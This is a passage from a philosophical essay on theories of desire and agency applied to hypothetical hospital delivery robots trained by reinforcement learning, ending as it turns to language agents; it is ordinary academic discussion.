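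The example of the noisy man does show that we see a purpose in behaviour when someone uses varied means to reach one result. But Quinn's complaint was that Radioman sees nothing worthwhile in what he does, and the same complaint applies to a man who sees nothing worthwhile in noise, however many ways he has to make it. The birdwatcher is different, because he presumably finds something worth watching. So Pineda-Oliva's reply works if a desire only has to explain what someone does, but not if it also has to make the action sensible from the agent's point of view.

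A bare reward maximiser is in much the same position as Radioman. Suppose an agent represents its reward signal and takes whatever action it expects to raise the signal most. It fetches blood because blood earns 10 points. If we ask why it pursues points, we can describe how it was built and trained, but that description doesn't include anything the agent finds good or pleasant about points. The robot that pursues blood rather than points raises the same problem about blood. However, Quinn stipulates that Radioman gets no pleasure from radios, whereas we would need evidence to say the same of a machine.

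### Pleasure in what one imagines

In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies says that Radioman lacks pleasure. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one imagines having it, or displeasure when one imagines not having it. Galen Strawson had suggested that the pleasure comes when a person believes she has got what she wanted. Smithies's counterexample is Charlotte, who wants to watch an unusual sport again but would lose interest as soon as she believed she would get the chance. She is therefore not disposed to feel pleased by believing that she will watch it, but she does enjoy imagining it.

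One argument for the theory is that we usually know what we want without watching ourselves act. A woman can find out whether she wants another glass of wine by imagining having one and noticing how she feels. If her desire were a disposition to act, it would be less clear how she could know about it except by inference, the way she knows what other people want. Smithies also argues that pleasure in the thought of something is a way of viewing it favourably, and so gives a person some reason to pursue it. Radioman has no such reason, because the thought of a radio playing doesn't please him.

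The theory also allows desires that lead to no action. Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who care a great deal about the weather but can't act, or even be disposed to act. It seems that they could want sunshine. Federico Lauria imagines a Romeo so depressed that he is disposed to do nothing, though he still wants Juliet to be well. Pineda-Oliva doubts that this is conceivable, but the brain-injured patients who reacted to larger rewards without working harder for them come fairly close to it.

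Fred Feldman's example of a Kantian is harder for Smithies. The Kantian does his duty because it is his duty, and takes no pleasure in doing it or in the thought of doing it. Smithies accepts that such a man may have no desire to do his duty, and says that his belief about what is right moves him instead. This view is consistent, but it means giving up Hume's claim that every action needs a desire, because it allows a person to deliberate and act for a reason without one. A Humean will reply that Smithies has described only one kind of desire.

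A reinforcement learner probably has no desires on this theory. The model-free robot doesn't even simulate a trip before making it. The model-based robot does, which resembles imagining, and the 8.1 it assigns to the simulated trip would be the nearest thing to pleasure. But a number that plays the role of pleasure isn't enough for Smithies. He argues that if we can't define feelings by their causes and effects, we can't define desires that way either. Carruthers allows unconscious pleasure, so his view is slightly more open to the model-based robot having desires.

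### Seeing something as good

Aristotle held that people wish for what seems good to them, and some philosophers now define desire in general this way, so that to desire something is for it to appear good to you. It needn't appear *morally* good, since a person can want to play with her hair. She also needn't believe that it is good, just as a stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight. Quinn thought that a person's motivation gives her a reason only if she thinks it is taking her towards something good. Smithies objects that children and animals can act sensibly without any such thought, so it helps to speak of appearances instead.

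This view is attractive because it explains why a desire gives someone a reason to act. If a swim in the river appears good to someone, she has some reason to take one. Turning on radios doesn't appear good to Radioman, so on this view he has no desire to do it.

The death of desire is a serious problem for the theory. After the woman has talked to her boss, the conversation may still seem to have been good, but she no longer wants to have it. Graham Oddie answers that the desires that lead to action are preferences about things we are still uncertain about. Pineda-Oliva objects that this makes desire end by stipulation, without explaining why it does. He adds that someone who must choose between two things he dislikes can prefer one without desiring it. Lauria proposes instead that a desire presents its object as something that ought to be so, and argues that a requirement lapses once it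 has been met. That may be true of a duty to answer a question, but a ban on smoking in class stays in force when nobody is smoking.

The same problem shows that the robot's reward model is a better candidate for an appearance of goodness than its value function. The value function does rank some situations above others, but the value drops to zero once the robot has collected the blood, because no reward remains to be earned on that trip. The blood is just as good after the robot collects it, and the reward model still gives it a 10.

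Even so, the 10 is a prediction of a number that the designers' code will produce, and a program can predict numbers without anything appearing good to it. This prediction differs from others in that the robot acts to bring about whatever gets a high one, but that difference is only the number's role in producing action. Pineda-Oliva makes the same point about people, arguing that if we explain "appearing good" by its causes and effects, we end up with the motivational theory again. So the robot sees blood as good only in a sense that adds little to saying that it is disposed to fetch blood.

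### Treating something as a reward

Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly look in the brain for whatever causes the actions, feelings and thoughts that we associate with desire, and they conclude that it is the reward system. On their view, to desire something (P) for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward", where a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) retells their example of Juan, a novice dancer who takes a matching step backwards and sees his partner smile. If the smile makes his brain release a signal that reinforces the step, then he wanted the smile, or something it stood for, such as her approval.

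This theory's main advantage is that one state in the brain can explain why people pursue what they want, enjoy getting it and learn how to get more of it. The theory doesn't define desire by any one of these effects, so a person can have a desire that never leads to action. It also gives the intuitive answer about Radioman, because a mere disposition to turn on radios doesn't make them rewards.

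But Quinn didn't say how Radioman learns. In a footnote, Pober raises the case of a modified Radioman whose reward system does respond when he turns on a radio, and leaves it for another paper. Each radio he turns on strengthens his tendency to turn on the next one. On the reward theory, he desires to turn on radios, although he still doesn't enjoy it or see any point in it. The learning explains his persistence, but it is hard to see how it gives him a reason. So Quinn's original case isn't a counterexample to the reward theory, but the modified one probably is, and it is also more like a robot in training.

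Pober thinks Arpaly and Schroeder have chosen the wrong part of the reward system. The system tracks both received and expected reward, and the learning signal depends on the difference between them. In a well-known experiment, monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the correct lever when a light blinked. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and a monkey at first expects nothing. The signal when the juice arrives is 1 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey learns what the light means, the light raises its expectation from 0 to 1 and produces the signal, while the juice produces 1 − 1 = 0. Dopamine activity in the monkeys' brains shifted from the juice to the light in this way.

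Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the part of the system that registers received reward. Pober objects partly on grounds of timing, since a monkey's desire for juice has to get it to the lever before there is any juice to register. He also describes Homer, who loved a chocolate bar as a child, buys one years later with his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. Homer surely wanted the bar, although it turned out not to be rewarding. Marge expects to hate frogs' legs but loves them when she tries them. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, she seems to have wanted them all along. They could say that she always wanted a certain kind of taste and didn't know that frogs' legs had it, but it is more natural to say that her desire began with the first bite.

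Pober proposes that to desire something is for one's reward system to predict that it will be rewarding. Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected this idea because predictions can be true or false and desires can't. Pober denies that this prevents desires from being predictions of reward. His view implies that a desire, such as Homer's, can in a way be mistaken, which Hume would have found hard to accept.

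Whether the robot has desires, and where they are, depends on which theory we choose. On the original theory, its desires would be in the reward function, and it would have them only while it was learning. If engineers deleted the reward function on Friday evening, a robot that wanted blood that afternoon would want nothing on Saturday, even though it made exactly the same trips. It is also doubtful that the desires would be the robot's own, since the reward function is in the training program. On Pober's theory, the desires would be in the value function. The model-free robot that went left and found laundry was in Homer's position, because it expected 8.1 and got 4.05. Its expectations would remain if the reward function were deleted, but they could no longer produce a learning signal, which is also part of a desire on Pober's theory. He describes the reward system by its inputs, its outputs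 and the calculation that links them, so a machine could in principle have one.

### What a successful interpretation ascribes

Daniel Dennett points out that we can predict what something will do from its physical make-up, from its design, or by asking what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do in its place. He calls the third method the intentional stance. In his view, if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system has those beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover, among its parts or anywhere else. His best-known example is a chess program. An opponent can't trace the program's calculations, but she can protect her queen by assuming that the program wants to take it.

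This view describes well how we treat other people, since almost nobody who attributes a desire to a friend has looked inside the friend's brain. It also implies that stones don't have desires, since attributing desires to them doesn't improve our predictions.

The theory is less convincing when two systems behave alike for very different reasons. On Dennett's view, a tic-tac-toe program that looks up its moves in a table wants to win as much as one that searches ahead, because the same interpretation predicts both. Radioman also has a desire on this view, since "he wants that radio on" predicts his behaviour perfectly. The Weather Watchers seem to have no desires, because they never do anything for us to predict.

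On this theory, the robot has desires. They belong to the whole robot, although the policy is the component that comes closest to having them, because it determines what the robot does. Before the porter moved the blood, "it wants blood" and "it wants to turn left" predicted the same turn at the junction. Afterwards, "it wants blood" still predicted what the model-based robot did, but it was wrong twice about the model-free robot. The model-based robot therefore has a stronger claim to a desire for blood, even though what is inside the robots doesn't count on this theory.

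### An agent without a reward term

If desires are in the reward or value function, an agent with neither might act without desires. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience developed by Karl Friston and others, describes such agents. An active inference agent constantly predicts what it will observe and tries to minimise surprise, which is roughly how improbable its observations are according to its model. When a prediction fails, the agent can either revise it or act to make it come true. If prediction explains everything the agent does, it seems to act on beliefs alone.

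Critics ask why such an agent wouldn't find a dark room and stay there, since it could predict everything it saw there. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum distinguish two versions of the theory, each with a different answer.

In the older version, the agent stubbornly makes optimistic predictions, for example that its stomach will be full. Hunger contradicts the prediction, so the agent leaves the room to eat. The philosopher Colin Klein objected to this account. Suppose a woman predicts that when she is thirsty she drinks water. The prediction must resist revision, or she could deal with her thirst by ceasing to expect a drink. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she has to revise it at once. She could build in an exception for contaminated water, but she would need other exceptions for almost every situation she might meet. Someone whose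 desires are separate from her predictions can stop wanting the water and leave her other beliefs as they are.

In the newer version, the agent scores each course of action by its expected free energy, and favours the lowest score:

expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk

Ambiguity is lower for actions from which the agent will learn something. Risk measures how far the observations the agent predicts are from the ones it prefers. If q is the predicted probability of an observation and c is its probability under the agent's preferences, the usual formula for risk is the sum of q × log₂(q/c) over all observations.

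Suppose the delivery robot's preferences assign 0.9 to an on-time parcel and 0.1 to a late one. It predicts a 0.5 chance of being on time if it goes left and 0.8 if it goes right. The risk is about 0.74 for left and 0.06 for right, so if the two corridors are equally ambiguous, it goes right. Now suppose an engineer swaps the preferences, so that a late parcel gets 0.9. The robot's predictions stay the same, and the risk is still about 0.74 for left but rises to 1.97 for right, so it goes left.

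The preferences therefore do what a desire does in the broad sense. Researchers in this field often call them "prior beliefs" because they take the form of probabilities, but Junker and colleagues argue for classifying them by how the agent uses them. They describe an agent that prefers to see red but lives somewhere entirely blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue but still prefers red. Its belief about what it will see is thus separate from its desire, as Hume would have said. Junker and colleagues also report that Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer reached a similar conclusion in 2022, arguing that some terms in the formula for expected free energy have the role and direction of fit of desires.

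Junker and colleagues go further and argue that the theory needs this division to explain agency in general. One attempt to do without it lets the agent learn its preferences the way it learns about the world, by counting what it observes. Junker and colleagues compare such an agent to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that he likes spaghetti. In simulations, agents of this type that met obstacles more often than the goal came to prefer the obstacles. The older version also can't easily explain how an agent chooses between two equally good options. So a theory that contains only predictions probably can't explain everything that agents do.

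Researchers who hoped to explain action by prediction alone ended up adding a component that functions like a desire. This makes it more likely that engineers can't build a competent agent without something like a desire. But Smithies would not count the component as a desire, because nobody has shown that the robot feels pleasure at being on time.

### Measuring agency in a maze

In 2026 Wilson and colleagues proposed using active inference to test AI systems for agency, including systems that don't use active inference themselves. They treat an agent's preferences over observations as its desires and stress that these preferences are not rewards. They measure agency by *empowerment*, the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions could carry about what it observes next. If each of n actions leads to a different observation, empowerment is log₂ n.

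They test this on a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. It cannot leave an arm once it enters, and from then on it sees the same thing whatever it does.

- At the start, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or shock. The agent can't tell their results apart, so in effect it has two actions, and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
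- In either arm, every action has the same result, and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.
- After it visits the cue, its three actions lead to three different observations, and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

The example shows how learning about the world can increase an agent's control over it. It is much less useful as a test for desire, because these figures don't depend on what the agent prefers. An agent that is eating the cheese it wanted scores 0, the same as one receiving shocks. Wilson and colleagues also consider a version of the measure that takes preferences into account, but an agent that loves cheese always scores 0 on it, because its preference leaves it only one thing to do.

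The result also depends on how the experimenter describes the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, which has 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. The researchers wrote the agent's preferences into its program themselves. To test a system that somebody else built by other means, they would first need a theory of desire to decide which of its states were preferences.

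### The verdicts compared

The table sets the theories against Radioman and the two robots, with Pober's version of the reward theory in a row of its own.

| What a desire is | Does Radioman have one? | Model-based robot | Model-free robot | Which part would be the desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to bring something about | Yes | Yes, if its model counts as beliefs | A habit rather than a desire | The value function, acting through the policy |
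| A disposition to feel pleasure in what one imagines | No | Probably not | No | None; values would qualify only if the robot felt them as pleasure |
| An appearance of something as good | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | The robot's learned copy of the reward function |
| Treating something as a reward that drives learning | Only if radios trigger such learning | Yes, during training | Yes, during training | The reward function |
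| Expecting something to be rewarding | Only if his reward system expects reward from radios | Yes, though less clearly once learning stops | Yes, though less clearly once learning stops | The value function |
| Whatever a successful interpretation ascribes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but "it wants blood" predicts it less well | No single part; the policy comes closest |

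## Whether a reinforcement learner chooses

An agent can have desires without choosing, as Aristotle thought animals and children do. So even if the hospital robot wants blood, whether it *chooses* the left corridor depends on how it comes to turn left.

### How a learner becomes an agent

Butlin thinks that reinforcement learners are agents in a minimal sense that doesn't require emotions or reflection on one's own motives. On what he calls the instrumental view, a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

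1. It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and the process serves to increase some form of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

One of his examples is Q-learning, a model-free method that a well-known program used to learn Atari video games to a human standard. Suppose a robot using this method has learned that turning right is worth 5.4 but knows nothing about the left corridor. It has a stored value of 0 for turning left at the junction and another 0 for going on from halfway down. After each step, the program moves the stored value of that step halfway towards a target:

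target = 0.9 × (reward just received + highest stored value in the next position)

The designers send the robot left four times, and each time it picks up blood worth 10 points.

| Trips left | Stored value of going on from halfway | Stored value of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 7.88 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 8.44 | 5.57 |

On the first trip, turning left earns nothing and leads to a position that still has a value of 0, so the value of the turn stays at 0. The next step earns 10 points, which raises the value of that step, and from the second trip on, this higher value raises the value of the turn. After four trips the robot has learned to go left without being sent, because the turn leads to the step that earns points, although the turn itself has never earned any.

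An image classifier can't learn in this way, because its feedback is just the correct label for each picture, with nothing about what comes next. Butlin also excludes programs that solve "bandit" problems, which are like working out which of several slot machines pays best. These programs learn from reward, but pulling one lever doesn't change what the others offer.

How the learner stores its information matters less. In a method called Monte Carlo control, the robot would average, over many trips, the total reward that followed each turn, without recording where the turn took it. Butlin still counts the robot as an agent, because where a turn leads affects those averages.

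On his view, whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned its behaviour. Suppose engineers record the trained robot's turns and use supervised learning to train a second robot to copy them. The two robots now behave identically, but he counts only the original as an agent, because it was trained on the consequences of its turns and the copy wasn't. The original remains an agent even after engineers switch off its learning, since its turns still result from that training.

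Butlin considers an alternative on which whether an output counts as an action depends on what happens in the system at the time, such as reasoning. He objects that this would make it hard to distinguish the image classifier from the Atari program, because neither does much reasoning before producing an output. This is a good objection if we are looking for minimal agency. But choice in the demanding sense involves deliberation, which happens at the time of acting, so we should expect neither program to have it.

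On Butlin's view, a program that searches for the best plan using a complete model supplied by its programmer is also not an agent, because it has learned nothing. Yet a visitor who plans her route with a map someone gave her is still deliberating. So deliberation is not necessary for agency in Butlin's sense, and apparently not sufficient either.

### Acting for reasons

Butlin argues that learners which use a model to search ahead act for reasons, because they act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals". For the model-based robot, one such fact is that the left corridor leads to blood. When its camera shows laundry there instead, the robot loses that reason and turns right.

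In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung objects that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, working out the value of an action from its likely results. The human brain may do something similar when it guides a hand towards a cup. The person can't reflect on those calculations or experience them consciously, so we wouldn't normally say they contain her reasons. Dung thinks a reason has to belong to the agent as a whole. He proposes that an agent acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and then endorse or revise them.

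Dung allows that some model-based learners might have beliefs. Such a learner would need informational states that it can combine flexibly with one another and with different motivations, and revise when it gets new evidence. The hospital robot may come close to this, but it never considers whether the blood is a good reason to turn left.

For Dung, acting for reasons is one of five dimensions of agency, and a system may score high on some and low on others. The two robots would have roughly these profiles:

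| Dimension | What raises the score | Model-free robot | Model-based robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Pursuing a state despite disturbances; working out the value of actions from their outcomes | Low | High |
| Autonomy | Acting without a prompt; relying on learning; developing goals the designer didn't supply | Moderate | Moderate |
| Efficacy | Affecting the physical world without human help | High | High |
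| Planning | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value; looking far ahead | Minimal | Higher, depending on how far it searches |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs; reflecting on one's reasons | None | Perhaps beliefs, but no reflection |

This is more informative than asking only whether the robots are agents, and it explains why people give conflicting answers to that question. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), for example, concentrates on intentional action. It observes that artificial agents are not known to have mental states as philosophers have traditionally discussed them, and takes this to suggest that they lack genuine agency. But artificial agents could have beliefs and desires without our knowing it, and a system without them could still score well on efficacy.

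Dung is right that searching ahead isn't always enough for acting for a reason. But the calculations that guide a person's hand serve something the person is already doing, whereas the robot's search determines where the whole robot goes, so its result is a better candidate for the robot's own reason. Requiring reflection may also be too demanding. A nurse who avoids a corridor because it is flooded has a reason, whether or not she evaluates it. She could evaluate it, which the robot can't, but Dung leaves open whether that ability is necessary. On balance, the model-based robot seems to act for reasons in a modest sense, and the model-free robot doesn't.

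### The robots and Aristotle's conditions

Aristotle asks for more than this. Both robots roughly meet his conditions about self-movement, knowledge and what is in the agent's power. Nobody pushes them down the corridor, and each could turn the other way, in that it would if its values were different. Both also register where they are, but the model-free robot doesn't know it is going to collect laundry, so Aristotle wouldn't count collecting it as voluntary.

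The model-free robot does not deliberate. At the junction it looks up two numbers, and nothing in that process connects the left corridor with blood. Its training resembles Aristotle's account of deliberation more closely than its behaviour does. Q-learning starts from the blood and passes credit back one step at a time to the turn, much as a doctor works back from a cure to fetching blankets. But this happened over several earlier trips, and the robot doesn't repeat the steps when it acts.

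The model-based robot does go through them. It searches forwards while Aristotle's doctor reasons backwards, but the difference seems minor, since both connect an end with something they can do now. The robot meets the demand for a single standard better than most people do, because it compares all outcomes by predicted reward.

Aristotle next requires the agent to settle on an act in preference to the alternatives and for the sake of the end. The model-free robot meets only the first half of this condition. It ranks left above right, but its trips to the laundry showed that it doesn't go left for the sake of blood. The model-based robot meets both halves if blood is an end for it.

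It is harder to say whether deliberating makes the model-based robot *desire* to turn left. People can conclude that they should do one thing and want to do another, as the weak-willed man does. The robot's program always takes the action with the higher value, so the 8.1 is both its evaluation of turning left and what makes it turn left. This is enough for a desire in the broad sense, but the robot needs no separate desire to act on its judgment. Engineers could separate judgment from motivation by giving a single robot both a planner and a set of stored values. The robot might then work out that only laundry was on the left and still turn left from habit.

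The model-based robot has the most difficulty meeting the condition that it wish for an end that seems good to it. Blood seems good to it only in the thin sense that its reward model assigns blood a 10. The model-free robot is further from meeting this condition, because it doesn't represent blood at all.

Aristotle can't object that the robot's end is fixed and that it never deliberates about whether to fetch blood, since he says that a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Even if Wiggins is right that people deliberate about what a vague end amounts to, the robot has no need to, because its designers have already told it exactly what earns points. The doctor differs from the robot in regarding his end as good.

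Aristotle's last condition is that the wish come from a settled character. The robot has stable tendencies acquired through practice, which is how Aristotle thinks people acquire their characters. But it has no feelings that practice could train, as far as anyone knows, and no idea of what it is to live well. If Price is right that choice requires such an idea, the robot does not choose. It comes closer to choosing if, as Vigo suggests, some choices have goals that belong only to a particular situation.

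So the model-based robot does much of the reasoning involved in choosing, but it seems to lack wish and character. If Aristotle is right that intellect produces no movement without desire, something in the robot must serve the function of wish, and the value of 10 that it assigns to blood seems to do so.

### Ends that someone else installed

Another objection is that the robot isn't really choosing, because its designers decided what it would pursue and it never chose to value blood. Wilson and colleagues note that the traditions of Kant and Mill treat autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons one has chosen oneself.

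In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier makes a related demand, defining agents as things that something can be "up to". The idea comes from the philosopher Helen Steward, who holds that agents *settle* what happens, so that whatever they do need not have happened. An animal's nature and surroundings limit what it can settle. It has to eat, for instance, but it settles when to eat, which way to go and how fast to chew. For Steward, an agent must at least settle *how* it does things, and more advanced agents may also settle more of *what* they do.

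Van Lier considers a "self-driving laboratory", in which an AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments and has a robotic platform carry them out. The laboratory runs without a researcher, which suggests autonomy. But it works in a very narrow field, and often in ways people set beforehand, so one could also call it a high level of automation. Van Lier doesn't decide between these descriptions.

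The hospital robot is in a similar position. It settles which corridor to take, while its designers settled that it would look for blood. This is compatible with Steward's minimum, since she doesn't require agents to settle all their ends. Determinism is a larger obstacle, because the robot's program and situation together determine which way it will turn. Steward holds that agency is incompatible with universal determinism, so if she is right, a deterministic robot settles nothing. Van Lier avoids this issue by holding only that if things *appear* to be up to a system, it makes sense to call it an agent. On this view, though, the robot could lose its agency when an observer reads its code.

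Van Lier also thinks that agents are partly unpredictable, because they can always depart from the stable patterns they follow, which depend on their nature, history and surroundings. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) points out a difficulty for definitions of this kind. If an agent is free only when no simple algorithm captures its behaviour, then a perfect optimiser isn't free. This seems a reason to doubt the definition. A nurse who always takes the quickest route to an emergency is no less an agent for being predictable. And if engineers made the robot toss a coin at the junction, its turn would be harder to predict but no more up to the robot.

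Some philosophers think the robot's ends aren't its own because it has nothing at stake. This view draws on a change of mind by Daniel Dennett, whose theory of interpretation makes it easy for machines to have desires. In 1978 he defended replacing the imaginary little man in the brain with a committee, an approach he reports revising in *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008). He came to think of individual neurons as tiny agents with something to gain. In one of his examples, reproduced in *dennett on the selfish neuron etc*, people wear a blindfold for eight weeks and the visual part of the brain starts adapting to touch. Dennett asks what the neurons gain by taking on the new work.

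*Desire homuncularism* develops this into the claim that a complex desire about the world must be built out of simpler desires in the agent's parts. It compares a typical company with a volunteer club. The company still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but the club's goals shift when it gains or loses a member, because they consist of what the members want. The club's goals are also harder to satisfy falsely, since someone would have to deceive each member, whereas altering a spreadsheet might be enough for the company. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and the hospital robot both resemble the company. Engineers can replace the robot's wheels or processor without changing what it fetches, and a false label on a crate might be enough to fool it.

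The comparison describes two ways for a group to have a goal, but it doesn't show that a mind's goals must be like the club's. There is also a problem with where the series of simpler desires ends. *Desire homuncularism* follows the scientist Terrence Deacon in starting from physical processes that sustain each other. If those processes don't care about anything, then caring must arise from parts that don't care, and we would need a further reason to think it couldn't do so in a robot. If they do care, caring requires very little. *Desire homuncularism* also allows that a non-biological system could have the right organisation.

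The usual reply to all these objections is that people don't choose their basic drives either. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, argues that hunger is an underived desire to eat, which serves to keep the body's energy in balance. A woman doesn't reason her way into being hungry, but she can still choose between soup and a sandwich. One could object that the robot's designers had a purpose in giving it its drives, whereas hunger evolved without anyone intending it. But a child whose parents deliberately brought her up to love music still chooses which concert to attend.

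But people can also revise what they want, which is a better reason for distinguishing them from the robot. Someone who craves cigarettes may wish she didn't, and try to lose the craving. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot, and who can determine her behaviour by rational reflection. This may mean forming higher-order desires, through which she identifies with some of her ordinary desires and rejects others. Mogensen includes this ability in a set of conditions that would together be enough for autonomy, but doesn't claim that they are necessary.

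The hospital robot's values change when its rewards change, but it can't evaluate whether it should value blood. Engineers could add a program that evaluates and edits its reward model, but they would have supplied the standards the program applies. People similarly revise some of their desires in light of others they did not choose. So the ability to revise one's desires comes in degrees. It may well be necessary for full autonomy, but it doesn't seem necessary for choosing a corridor, since a man who had never questioned his desire to heal could still deliberate about how to do it and choose blankets.

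### Whether long tasks require wanting

Even if the robot can manage its short trips without wanting blood, a harder job might require it to want something. Spurrett (2018), in *Affording Affordances*, recommends a system of preferences as a good way to select among possible actions, but that doesn't show it is the only way.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made the stronger claim in 2023 that success at long, difficult tasks goes together with wanting in a behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

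Suppose the hospital asks a robot to keep its blood bank stocked for a year. Lifts will break, roads will flood and suppliers will close. Nobody can write a complete plan in advance, so the robot has to keep finding new ways to reach the same target. If it switched targets whenever something went wrong, the blood would run out. Soares adds that the target needn't be what the system was trained for. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people wanted things like good food and companionship, and they invented birth control.

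Soares admits that his main claim is close to a tautology. If "wanting" an outcome just means reliably reaching it despite obstacles, then a robot that does so wants it by definition, and we learn nothing about how the robot works inside. But his argument also suggests a claim about mechanism. A table of the right responses to every possible mishap would be impossibly large, so a successful system probably needs something that keeps the target in place while it works out new routes, which would be a desire in the broad sense.

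Critics reply that a program can plan for a goal that only someone else wants. A program that is asked every morning how to keep a blood bank stocked would answer equally well if asked how to empty it, so it doesn't appear to want either result. Similarly, a chess program can plan many moves ahead but does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board.

Defenders of Soares can answer that the program isn't doing the long task by itself. Somebody has to repeatedly ask the same question and carry out the answers, and the program and that person together do keep returning to one target. They also point out that being able to plan for an outcome without wanting *that* outcome is different from being able to plan without wanting anything.

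Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author explore how far such a separation could go in *decomposing agency capabilities without desires*. They divide agency into four capacities, which are having goals, planning, being aware of the situation and being able to carry out a plan. People have all four, but the capacities can belong to different parts of a larger system:

- A coach suggests plans to a client, who supplies the goal and describes the situation.
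- A company's board of directors understands the situation and makes plans for it, while the goal of increasing shareholder value comes with the company.
- An employee building a website to someone else's design works out the details without knowing why the employer wants it.
- A doctor treating a patient in a coma does everything except supply the goal, which comes from the patient's wishes.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-author treat a planner as something that takes a goal and a description of the situation and outputs an action that would help achieve the goal. A planner seems able to do this without sharing the goal, just as a householder can work out how a burglar would get into her house without wanting to burgle it. But Cotton-Barratt and his co-author acknowledge that in practice it may be hard to build a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it goals of its own, which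 could distort its plans. A commenter adds that parts developed separately may work less well than parts developed together, because what an agent needs to notice depends on what it is trying to do.

These examples show that whatever deliberates need not have the desire, but not that a whole system can choose without one, because in every case something supplies a goal. A planner that receives no goal has nothing to plan for, which is close to Aristotle's claim that practical thinking begins from an object of desire. The company is the hardest case for Aristotle, since nobody need desire shareholder value as such. But a goal that only directs planning is still a motivational state in the broad sense, if we are willing to attribute states to companies.

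The engineering claim that a competent agent must have something like a desire is therefore too strong for simple tasks. The model-free robot fetches blood reliably until someone moves the blood, yet it has no inner state that represents blood as a goal. Its two stored numbers count as a desire only if a desire need not be directed at an outcome. The claim is much more plausible for tasks that last a year and keep changing, but Soares and his critics offer arguments and examples rather than a proof that no other design could succeed.

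### Whether choice depends on a frame of reference

If a nurse supplies the goal, a program supplies the plan and a robot does the fetching, then which of them is the agent seems to depend on where we draw the agent's boundary. Abel and colleagues argue that any verdict on agency depends on such decisions. They start from four conditions, which require a system to have a boundary, originate its own actions, have a goal and adapt what it does to pursue that goal. A frame of reference is a set of commitments that determines how to apply all four.

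The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example in which the boundary between a person and her surroundings depends on what she is doing. We may count a stick she is holding as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on how she is using it. Whether a system originates its actions can also depend on which causal variables we include. A wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't originate its fall, but the answer in a more complicated case may change with the variables we use. Whether a system adapts can likewise depend on how we describe it. If a robot with a fixed policy goes left at one junction and right at another, it adapts to its position in one frame. In another frame it doesn't adapt, because it always does the same thing in the same place.

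Whether the model-free robot seems to deliberate can depend on what we count as part of the system. The robot alone looks up two numbers. If we include the training program and the weeks of practice, the system has worked back from the blood to the turn at the junction, which looks a little more like deliberation. But this larger system still sent the robot to collect the laundry, because it had worked back from the blood before the porter moved it.

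Something can depend on a frame without being a matter of convention. A seated passenger is at rest relative to her train and moving fast relative to the track, and we can't change either fact by agreeing to. Abel and colleagues claim more than dependence when they call the commitments in a frame arbitrary. Yet they also say it is unclear which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, which leaves open whether some frames are better than others. They acknowledge that they haven't precisely defined a frame or formally proved their claim. Dung, who also relies on interpretation to identify minimal goals, holds that these goals consist of objective patterns in behaviour and don't exist only relative to an interpreter.

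Others think the word "agent" picks out a real category. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies its essential property as the ability to model what would result from one's actions. By that standard, only the model-based robot is an agent, whereas Butlin counts the model-free robot as well. This disagreement may be partly verbal, since the ability to model outcomes and a history of learning from them are both real properties, and each helps explain how a system behaves.

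How we use the word "choose" is partly a matter of convention too, but once we have defined it, whether an agent chooses depends in large part on facts about the agent. Suppose we mean comparing the predicted outcomes of several actions and acting on the result. The model-based robot does that at the junction and the model-free robot doesn't, which explains why only one of them turned right when it saw the laundry. If we also require that the end seem good to the agent, we need a theory of what it is for something to seem good, and evidence about the robot, to tell whether it meets the requirement. We can't find that out by redrawing the boundary.

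## Whether language agents want what they pursue

The hospital robot's end, if it has one, is a number in its reward model, whereas a language agent's end is usually given in words. Such an agent is a large language model, a program that produces text, running in a loop with a memory, a stated goal and some means of acting. Suppose the hospital uses one to order blood. An administrator types "keep the blood bank stocked" into a file, and every morning the agent checks the stock, compares suppliers and places orders by email. When one supplier runs out, it finds another. This behaviour looks more like wanting something than turning at a junction does. But the words in the file may describe a desire that the agent doesn't have, just as a job advertisement can describe an employee before anyone has been hired.

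### A goal in words

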